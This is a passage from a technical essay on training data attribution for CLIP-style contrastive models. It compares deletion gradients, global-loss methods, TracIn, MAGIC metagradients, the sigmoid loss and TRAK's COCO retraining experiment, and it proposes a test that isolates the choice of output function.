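Now remove pair $n$ from the dataset and keep the batch size at $N$. Pair $n$'s own expected loss disappears. Any other pair $i$ used to share its batch with pair $n$ with probability $\pi = \frac{N-1}{M-1}$, and in those batches a random pair $r$ now takes the place of pair $n$. With $C$ for the other $N-2$ pairs in the batch, the total change is

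$$\bar L-\bar L^{(-n)} = \mathbb{E}_A[L_n(A)] + \pi\sum_{i\neq n}\mathbb{E}_{C,r}\big[L_i(C\cup\{n\})-L_i(C\cup\{r\})\big]$$

The first term is the pair's own role and the second is its role as a negative. This is the replacement intervention from earlier, with the new pair drawn at random from the remaining data, as the expected loss requires. There are $M-1$ other pairs and $\pi(M-1) = N-1$, so the second term is $N-1$ times an average effect on one other pair.

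We can extend the running example with a fourth pair whose image and text have similarity 4 with each other and 0 with everything else. There are then four possible batches of three pairs.

| Pair removed | Own role | Role as a negative | Drop in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog on a beach | 0.337 | 0.265 | 0.602 |
| dog on grass | 0.337 | 0.265 | 0.602 |
| red bus | 0.072 | −0.265 | −0.193 |
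| unrelated pair | 0.072 | −0.265 | −0.193 |

Removing the bus pair raises the expected loss because the two dog pairs then meet in every batch. Before the removal, the beach pair met the grass pair in only two of its three possible batches. For any dataset, the pairs' contributions as negatives sum to zero. With a fixed batch size, a pair counts as a negative only to the extent that it is harder or easier than the average pair.

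This seems to conflict with the deletion formula for a single batch, where every pair's contribution as a negative is positive. The conflict hardly matters for ranking training pairs, because in a large dataset the random replacement adds almost the same gradient whichever pair it replaces. Subtracting the same vector from every training-side gradient shifts all scores for a query by the same amount, so their order stays the same. It also wouldn't change the result of an LDS test with subsets of equal size. One can therefore average the deletion gradient over random batches and, if the sign or size of the scores matters, subtract its mean over all pairs. This argument follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested it on a trained CLIP model.

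### When batches and the whole dataset agree

Comparing every pair with the entire dataset would be simpler than using batches. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) proves that the average loss over all possible batches isn't a constant multiple of the whole-dataset loss, but that the two have the same minimisers in two special cases. The main one is when the number of pairs is at most one more than the embedding dimension.

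The agreement requires every possible batch. With batches of two, leaving out even one batch changes the solution, because no term then pushes the two pairs in that batch apart. Real training uses a tiny fraction of these batches. In the example with 80,000 pairs, 100 epochs contain about 13,300 of the more than $10^{1500}$ possible batches.

These theorems are of little use for attribution because Cho and colleagues optimise each embedding as a free vector, not as the output of a shared encoder. At the optimum in the main case, each image has the same embedding as its caption, and any two different pairs have a cosine similarity of $-1/(M-1)$. With four pairs this is −1/3, and removing any one of them changes it to −1/2, so a photo of a bus has the same influence as a photo of a dog. In CLIP, pairs have different influences because they share an encoder. The condition on dimension would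 also allow only 513 pairs with 512-dimensional embeddings, far fewer than in practice.

Some models train on a loss that compares each example with the whole dataset. *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SogCLR, an algorithm for this, originally for image-only models. The loss's gradient contains the reciprocal of a sum of exponentials over the dataset, and the reciprocal of a batch's sum is a biased estimate of it. For training that uses the batch's sum, Yuan and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining gradient that shrinks with the batch size $N$ as $1/\sqrt N$ but doesn't vanish with longer training. They interpret this bound as a lower limit on the error, although the theorem gives only an upper limit.

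SogCLR stores a running estimate of the sum for each example and updates it whenever the example appears in a batch. With batches of 256, it reached 69.4% accuracy on ImageNet using a linear classifier fitted to its features, while the standard method reached 69.3% with batches of 8,192. *FastCLIP* (Wei, Ye and colleagues, 2024) extends the algorithm to image-caption training on up to 315 million pairs.

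For such a model, the deletion formula applies directly, with the whole dataset as a single batch. The factor $1-p$ in TRAK needs to change, however. In one direction, the global loss of pair $i$ is proportional to $\log(\varepsilon+g_i)$, where $g_i$ is the average of $e^{S_{ij}-S_{ii}}$ over all other pairs and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives the weight

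$$\frac{g_i}{\varepsilon+g_i}$$

The ordinary batch loss has the same form with $\varepsilon = 1/(N-1)$, which makes the weight $1-p$. For a well-learned pair with $g_i = 10^{-6}$, the weight is 0.03 in a batch of 32,768. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ it would be 0.99. The loss is then nearly linear in the margin, and TRAK's argument from logistic regression no longer holds. An influence function that uses the Hessian of the global loss suits these models better.

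The stored estimates also let pairs affect each other without being in the same batch. If the beach pair and the grass pair share a batch in one epoch, the beach pair's running sum still includes part of the grass pair's contribution when the beach pair next appears. A method that follows the training run has to track these estimates along with the model's parameters.

### Adding up gradients over checkpoints

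Another way to deal with shuffling is to attribute the run that actually happened. TracIn does this by following the query's output through training. One step of plain gradient descent on batch $B_t$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ changes the output by approximately

$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f(\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\nabla L_{B_t}(\theta_t)$$

If the batch loss is a sum of separate losses, each example gets its own share of this change. TracIn adds up an example's shares over saved checkpoints.

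There are two ways to divide a CLIP training step among the pairs in the batch. Shares based on each pair's own loss $L_i$ add up to the whole change but leave out the pair's role as a negative. The removal gradient includes that role, but its shares don't add up to the whole change. In the three-pair batch, the gradient for the similarity between the beach photo and "dog on grass" is 0.531. Removing either dog pair eliminates all of it, so the removal gradient counts the full 0.531 in both pairs' shares.

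The removal version requires the contents of each batch. Training code rarely saves them, but a saved random seed is usually enough to reconstruct the order of the examples. TracIn also uses only a few checkpoints, and most pairs weren't in the batch at those steps. For these pairs, one has to draw the rest of the batch at random, which means using the expected batch loss again.

The larger problem is that the effect of an early training update may grow or disappear over thousands of later steps, but TracIn counts it as if it stayed the same. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a baseline that multiplied gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero. Using several checkpoints should help, but TracIn would still ignore how later training changes each update's effect.

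### Differentiating through the training run

Metagradient methods account for later training by treating the entire run as a function from weights on the training examples to $f$. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiate this function exactly. They fix the initial parameters and the data order so that repeating the run gives the same model. They start from the gradient of $f$ at the final parameters and work backwards one step at a time. At each step, they record how the weights of the examples in that batch affected $f$, then carry the gradient back to the previous state.

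Storing every state would take too much memory, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others by repeating parts of the run. In tests that dropped 1% of the training data at random, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. Each query takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. For more than about 30 queries, the total exceeds the compute needed to train the 100 CLIP models that Park and colleagues used. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce the compute per query by recovering the scores for many queries at once.

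MAGIC predicts how one specific model would have turned out with different data. For CLIP, this prediction depends on how the run happened to shuffle pairs into batches. If the beach and grass pairs never shared a batch, MAGIC correctly finds no direct effect of one as a negative for the other. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over several runs to predict the typical effect instead. For two particular pairs, this takes many runs, because the number of times they share a batch still varies by 37% around its mean with 10 runs and by 12% with 100.

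The results also come from settings that favour the method. It needs smooth training, in which small changes in the weights cause proportionate changes in the output, and standard training often isn't smooth. *MathaMAGICal* found an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full run of a model with 86 million parameters, even after limiting the size of the gradients, but 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps in a larger model. Exact metagradients are therefore probably more reliable for fine-tuning CLIP or for the end of its training than for a full run from scratch.

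### How weights enter CLIP's loss

MAGIC's formula puts a weight in front of each example's gradient, so applying it unchanged to CLIP would leave a pair with weight zero in place as a negative. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, in an appendix on their CLIP experiment. They give every pair in the data an extra weight $\omega_i$, initially zero, at one chosen training step $k$. The pair's total weight at that step is

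$$a_i = \omega_i + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if pair } i \text{ is in batch } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the image-to-caption half of the loss becomes

$$-\sum_i a_i\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{e^{S_{ii}}+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\,e^{S_{ij}}}$$

The other half of the loss swaps images and captions. The printed formulas lack the minus sign. A pair's weight multiplies its own loss and its exponential in every other pair's denominator. In its own denominator, the match always has weight 1. Setting $\omega_i = 1$ for a pair outside the batch is equivalent to adding it to the batch, and setting $\omega_i = -1$ for a pair inside the batch removes both its own loss and its exponential from the other pairs' denominators.

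The derivative with respect to $\omega_n$ at zero is the pair's own loss plus one term for each softmax in which the pair is a negative. For a pair already in the batch, that term is the probability $q$, the same as in the corrected version of ECIF. For a pair outside the batch, it is $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the pair would get after joining. The exact change in loss, $-\log(1-q)$, always lies between the two. For the beach pair, the terms sum to 0.418 if the pair starts in the batch and 0.530 if it starts outside, while the exact changes sum to 0.469. The method therefore underestimates the effect of removing hard negatives and overestimates the effect of adding them.

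Engstrom and colleagues ran the experiment on the small version of DataComp, a competition in which entrants choose training data for a fixed CLIP training procedure. They trained for 3,125 steps with batches of 4,096 and applied the weights only at step 2,800. They used the resulting scores to add or remove copies of training pairs, then retrained and repeated this. The selected data improved the average score on 38 tasks over the previous best method by about as much as that method improved it over unfiltered data.

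This is strong evidence that metagradients can choose useful CLIP data, but weaker evidence about individual scores. Each round scored all candidates against the same batch of 4,096. This makes the scores comparable, but a candidate's role as a negative depends on whether that batch contains similar pairs. The gradient also passed through only the last 325 steps, which avoids most of the problems with long runs. The result doesn't separate the benefit of weighting the denominators from that of the rest of the method.

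MAGIC could use the same weighted loss at every training step. With plain gradient descent, one could also replace the derivative at each step with the exact removal gradient, which would correct the error for hard negatives. The forward-mode calculation from the previous section would then score a whole batch in one pass, taking as its direction the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards. This combination is untested.

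### The sigmoid loss

Much of this difficulty comes from the softmax, which makes every candidate's probability depend on all the others. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, remove it. Their model, SigLIP, makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each combination of an image and a caption. The loss for image $i$ and caption $j$ is

$$\ell_{ij} = \log\Big(1+e^{-y_{ij}(S_{ij}+b)}\Big)$$

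where $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and $b$ is a learned bias. The batch loss is the sum of all $N^2$ terms, divided by $N$. The bias starts at −10 because almost all combinations are wrong, and without it the first updates would be very large. (The published equation has the opposite sign for $b$, but the pseudocode agrees with the formula here.) SigLIP outperformed softmax training at batch sizes below about 16,000 and did about as well at larger ones.

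Zhai and colleagues write that the loss processes every image-text pair independently, but "pair" there means any combination of an image and a caption. A training pair still appears in $2N-1$ of the terms, once for its match and $2(N-1)$ times as a negative. In the three-pair batch with $b = -3$, the terms before dividing by $N$ are:

| | "dog on a beach" | "dog on grass" | "red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
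| image 1 (dog on a beach) | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.049 |
| image 2 (dog on grass) | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| image 3 (red bus) | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.313 |

Removing pair 1 deletes the first row and first column, whose terms sum to 1.417. The match's term is only 0.313 of this, so a standard influence function that weights that term alone would miss most of the pair's contribution, as it does with the softmax loss.

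Removing a pair is much simpler with this loss, though. The four terms that don't involve pair 1 stay the same, and so do their gradients. With the softmax, removing pair 1 took away more than nine tenths of the pull between the grass photo and its own caption, but here that pull doesn't change. The pair's role as a negative is a plain sum, so the removed loss has no approximation error, even with hard negatives. Removing two pairs together deletes the sum of their separate parts, with the two terms they share counted only once.

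The expected batch loss also has an exact formula that needs no sampling of batches. Without the division by $N$, it is

$$\bar L = \sum_i \ell_{ii} + \frac{N-1}{M-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\ell_{ij}$$

for one epoch. The factor in front of the second sum is the meeting probability, 0.0075 in the example with 80,000 pairs. Unlike with the softmax, a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of this loss over the whole dataset.

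TRAK's derivation suits the sigmoid loss because each term is already a logistic regression with output $S_{ij}+b$. Removing a training pair means dropping every row that contains its image or its caption, just as the two-row version for CLIP drops two rows. One backward pass through the sum of these terms gives the pair's training-side gradient. The Gram matrix is harder to compute because one epoch has 48 million image-caption combinations, compared with 80,000 pairs. A random sample of combinations, with matches and negatives weighted as in the expected loss, might be enough to estimate it, but this also needs testing.

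## Evidence on whether the choice changes the top-ranked training pairs

Two outputs can give different top-ranked training pairs even when the model, the estimator and the training-side gradients are the same. In a model with two parameters, for example, suppose all training pairs have equal weight and the training loss curves equally in every direction, so the inverse Hessian doesn't affect the ranking. The first parameter controls how strongly the beach photo's embedding reflects the dog, and the second how strongly it reflects the beach. Raising the first by 1 raises the photo's similarity to both the match, "dog on a beach", and the hard negative, "dog on grass", by 1. Raising the second by 1 raises only the similarity to the match, also by 1. The match's gradient is therefore (1, 1) and the hard negative's is (1, 0). With that single negative, the margin's gradient is the difference,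 (0, 1).

Training pair A, a dog indoors, moves the parameters by (2, 0). Training pair B, an empty beach, moves them by (0, 1). The scores are dot products:

| | Plain similarity, gradient (1, 1) | Margin, gradient (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A (dog indoors) | 2 | 0 |
| B (empty beach) | 1 | 1 |

Training pair A ranks first for plain similarity because it teaches the model a feature that the matching caption and its competitor share. That feature brings the photo closer to both captions but doesn't help the model choose between them. Pair B ranks first for the margin because it teaches the model the feature that distinguishes the two captions.

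With more negatives, the result depends on how much weight the hard negative has. If "dog on grass" has a share $w$ of the negatives' weight and the other captions respond to neither feature, the margin's gradient is $(1-w,\ 1)$. A then scores $2(1-w)$ and B still scores 1, so the order flips at $w = 0.5$. In the running example, $w$ is 0.953 and A scores 0.09. With 300 negatives and no logit scale, as in TRAK's library code, $w$ would be about 0.004 and A would score 1.99, so the margin would rank these two pairs in the same order as plain similarity does.

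Curvature can also make the two outputs agree on the top pair. Suppose the training set has many dogs, so that the loss has four times the curvature along the first parameter. A's score for plain similarity then falls from 2 to 0.5, and B ranks first under both outputs. This may be common, since features learned from many training pairs are often the ones that a match shares with its competitors. The algebra shows that the choice of output can change the top pair, but measuring how often it does would require experiments.

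### TRAK's experiment on MS COCO

Park and colleagues provide the main retraining evidence for CLIP. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder and a Transformer text encoder on MS COCO for 100 epochs in batches of 600. They scored the training pairs for 100 random validation queries using the TRAK settings given earlier (100 models and 20,000 numbers per gradient).

For each query, they removed the highest-ranked training pairs, retrained from scratch ten times, and measured how far the similarity between the query's image and caption fell. They repeated this with two other rankings. One used TracIn, and the other used the training pairs nearest to the query in CLIP's embedding space, averaging the image-to-image and caption-to-caption cosines. Park and colleagues give the average drops for two removal sizes:

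| Training pairs removed per query | Nearest neighbours | TracIn | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The test took 6,000 training runs, with ten retrainings for every query, ranking and removal size. Removing TRAK's top 50 pairs lowered the similarity more than removing the 400 nearest neighbours. The effect was concentrated at the top of TRAK's list, where removing the first 50 pairs lowered the similarity by about 0.003 per pair, compared with about 0.0006 per pair for the next 350. Park and colleagues describe TracIn's effect as not significant.

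Park and colleagues divide each cosine by the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of image-caption similarities in the dataset, so these drops aren't in units of raw cosine. If those percentiles were 0.1 and 0.4, a drop of 0.36 would be about 0.11 in raw cosine. They report similar results with other metrics.

For one query, the nearest neighbour in CLIP's embedding space was a picture of a polar bear, but TRAK gave it a negative score, meaning that TRAK predicts training on it made the query's match worse. For the giraffe photo mentioned earlier, captioned "a couple of animals that are walking around the grass", the nearest neighbours were pictures of giraffes with captions that mention giraffes, unlike TRAK's top pairs. TRAK's most negative pairs included two skiers in the snow and "a couple of trunks stacked on top of each other". The trunks caption begins with the same words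 as the query's but belongs to a picture with no animals, which may explain its negative score.

The examples suggest that TRAK doesn't rank by resemblance alone, but they can't show which ranking is better. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues traced facts that a language model had learned. BM25, a standard text-search method, was much better than TRAK at finding training passages that stated the fact. Yet removing TRAK's top passages lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by 34%, more than twice as much as removing BM25's. So a plausible-looking list of top-ranked examples is weak evidence that either the attribution method or the chosen model output is a good one.

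### What the experiment leaves open

The COCO experiment scores pairs for the summed margins but measures the effect of removing them on the normalised cosine. A large drop in the cosine shows that these pairs matter for it, but other pairs could matter more. In the two-parameter example, ranking by the margin selects B, and removing B lowers the similarity by 1. This kind of test would count that as a success, even though removing A would have lowered the similarity by 2.

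The normalised cosine isn't a substitute for a margin either. If one photo moves away from every caption, the dataset's percentiles hardly change, so the photo's normalised cosine still falls.

Nor do the baselines isolate the output. The nearest-neighbour ranking uses no gradients and no output function, so it isn't the same as running TRAK with the cosine as $f$. TracIn does use a different output, the loss, but it also lacks TRAK's reweighting matrix, $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$. That matrix alone could explain the gap. Park and colleagues removed parts of TRAK one at a time on CIFAR-2, the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and kept the margin as the output throughout:

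| Change to TRAK | LDS on CIFAR-2 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.499 |
| average the complete scores over models, not the two factors separately | 0.416 |
| restore the curvature weights $p(1-p)$ | 0.403 |
| drop the weight $1-p$ | 0.391 |
| drop the reweighting matrix | 0.056 |

TracIn's LDS on CIFAR-2 was also 0.056. The result may not carry over exactly from a two-class classifier to CLIP, but it is a good reason not to credit TRAK's lead over TracIn to the margin. Smaller changes also matter, because changing the output on the training side usually changes the weight too, and dropping the weight on CIFAR-2 lowered the LDS by 0.11.

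Removal tests also cover only part of the ranking. Park and colleagues removed pairs with the highest scores, so their results don't show whether the polar bear hurt the match. An LDS test would have used the whole ranking, but they report one only for three image-classification datasets and a question-answering task.

### The closest related studies

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare output functions, or sets of negatives, for CLIP while keeping the attribution method fixed. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces the behaviour of vision-language models to training examples through specific phrases and image regions. It finds that visual evidence can substantially change the attributions, but comparing output functions is not among its main contributions. The retraining experiments with ECIF, in *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence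 Function*, and with the Versatile Influence Function test the methods, not the choice of output for CLIP.

The closest evidence on negatives comes from data selection, where Wang and colleagues' s-CLIPLoss score chose better training pairs than cosine similarity did. Average performance on 38 tasks improved by 0.4% to 3.0% across three scoring models.

The pairs that move in this ranking resemble A and B. Pairs with vague captions move down, and pairs with very specific content, such as one about American football, move up. This supports the idea that negatives change which pairs rank highest. But the score measures how well a pair's own image and caption match. It uses no query or gradients, and a poorly matched pair could still have a large influence. The accuracy gains also don't show how many of the selected pairs changed.

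*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares several attribution methods for language models. Methods that rely on different kinds of information, such as gradients and surface similarity, agree little on the full ranking of the training data. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that these methods can still perform similarly on later tasks because they agree on the relative importance of documents. The paper varies the attribution method rather than the model output, but its measures can also be used to compare outputs. These include the correlation between complete lists of scores and how often two methods agree on which of two documents ranks higher.

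### A test that isolates the choice

The COCO setup would be a good starting point because its models are small enough to retrain hundreds of times. The estimator should stay the same throughout, with the trained logit scale in every softmax and no soft-thresholding. Thresholding sets most scores to zero (on ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 nonzero scores per query), which could create or hide differences between lists. Only one of these choices should change at a time:

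| Choice to vary | Settings to compare | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Query output | cosine, each margin, summed margins, summed log-softmax scores | negatives, training side |
| Number of negatives for the query | 600 or 5,000 random held-out pairs | output, training side |
| Kind of negatives for the query | 600 random or 600 closely competing held-out pairs | output, training side |
| Training-side gradient | TRAK's single weight, two rows per pair, removal from the whole batch | query output and its negatives |

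Starting with changes to the output on the query side takes far less computation. With about 80,000 training pairs and 100 models, the training features require 8 million gradients, or 16 million with two rows per pair. Once these are saved, each new output for 100 queries requires only 10,000 more.

Two checks can catch coding errors before any retraining. First, for a single model and a single matching direction, the margin and the log-softmax score must rank training pairs identically on the query side. Second, the scores for the two directional margins must add up to the score for their sum.

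One way to compare two outputs is to count how many of their top $k$ pairs they share for each query, using $k$ = 50 and 400 as in the COCO experiment. Two random lists of 400 from 80,000 pairs would share about two. We can interpret an overlap of, say, 55% only if we also know how much the list for a single output changes from one set of models to another, because TRAK's scores are noisy with few models. On CIFAR-2, its LDS was 0.096 with one model and about 0.5 with 100.

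One can measure this noise by splitting the models into two halves of 50 and computing a cosine list and a margin list from each half. Suppose lists for the same output share 60% of their pairs across halves. If the cosine list from one half shares 55% of its pairs with the margin list from the other, their disagreement is mostly noise, whereas a 20% overlap would indicate a real difference between the outputs. Both comparisons must use different halves because lists from the same models share random errors and would look too similar.

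Sampled negatives need the same treatment. An experiment should first compare the top lists from five random reference sets of equal size with each other, then compare random sets with sets of close competitors. All five random sets should use the same models, so that only the negatives differ.

One could save compute by taking several checkpoints from each run, but all checkpoints from the same run must then go in the same half. On CIFAR-10, TRAK had an LDS of 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five independent runs, compared with 0.355 with 100 independent runs.

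A single set of retrained models is enough to compute LDS for every output, because each model only has to encode the queries and the reference set again. An experiment could follow the standard protocol of 500 training runs and record every output for every query. It could then test each list of scores against each recorded output, including the ones it wasn't computed for.

Scores are best compared when they are tested against the same recorded output. If, for example, scores for the cosine predict the recorded cosine with an LDS of 0.21, and scores for the margin predict the recorded cosine with an LDS of 0.20, the choice of output barely matters for predicting the cosine. Comparing the LDS of cosine scores tested on the cosine with the LDS of margin scores tested on the margin is much less informative, because the test changes along with the scores.

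*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives an example in which a sum of scores fails to predict an output. The training data is split into four groups, and the output is 1 only if training includes group 1 or 2 (or both) and also group 3 or 4 (or both). In CLIP's case, the first two groups might teach "dog" and the other two "beach". By symmetry, each group gets a score of 1/4. Training on groups 1 and 2 gives an output of 0 and training on groups 1 and 3 gives 1, but the scores sum to 1/2 in both cases. For this reason, a margin that depends on learning two features together could have a low LDS even if its individual scores are right.

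On CIFAR-2, queries with a high LDS on subsets containing 50% of the data also tended to have a high LDS on 75% subsets. CLIP may behave differently because the same pairs appear together in batches more often when the dataset is smaller, so it would be worth repeating part of the test at 75%.

**Removal and retraining.** The overlap between two lists can make their difference look larger than it is, since they may contain different near-duplicates with the same effect. Retraining without the listed pairs settles whether the effects differ, and the test is more sensitive when only the pairs on which the lists disagree are removed. To compare the cosine with the summed margins, one retraining leaves out the pairs that only the cosine ranks in its top 400, and another leaves out an equal number that only the margins rank in their top 400. A third leaves out the same number of random pairs,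 a comparison that the COCO experiment lacks.

The experiment should then measure the cosine, both margins and the similarity to the strongest competing caption for each retrained model. If the constructed example describes what happens in real models, removing the cosine's pairs will lower the cosine more, and removing the margins' pairs will lower the margins more. If both removals lower every output equally, the difference between the lists matters little in practice. With 20 queries and ten seeds, the three removals take 600 training runs, a tenth of the number in the COCO experiment. Only half of the queries should have one dominant competitor, because the lists will probably differ most where a hard negative has most of the weight.

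Removing the pairs with the most negative scores would test cases like the polar bear. The query's output should rise afterwards, and if it doesn't, the negative end of the ranking isn't reliable.

Ten seeds are enough for an average over queries but probably not for a single query. Suppose the normalised cosine varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two averages of ten runs then has a standard error of 0.09, which is more than half the drop of 0.16 from removing TRAK's top 50 pairs. Averaging over 20 queries reduces it to 0.02. The problem is more severe when only one example is removed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The outputs after different removals were so noisy and so similar that predictions of them had almost no correlation with single retrainings. The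 correlation appeared only after averaging over many seeds. The seeds should change the order of the data as well as the initial parameters, since both affect the result.

A smaller version of the test could use MAGIC instead of TRAK. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the training algorithm from the measurement on the trained model, so one can replace a cosine with a margin without changing the training run. Fixing the initial parameters and data order keeps differences between seeds from affecting the comparison. Each combination of query and output takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so ten queries and two outputs would take the equivalent of 60 to 100 runs. The test would work best for fine-tuning. If the cosine and the margin gave different top pairs under TRAK but the same ones under MAGIC, TRAK's approximations would be the likely cause.
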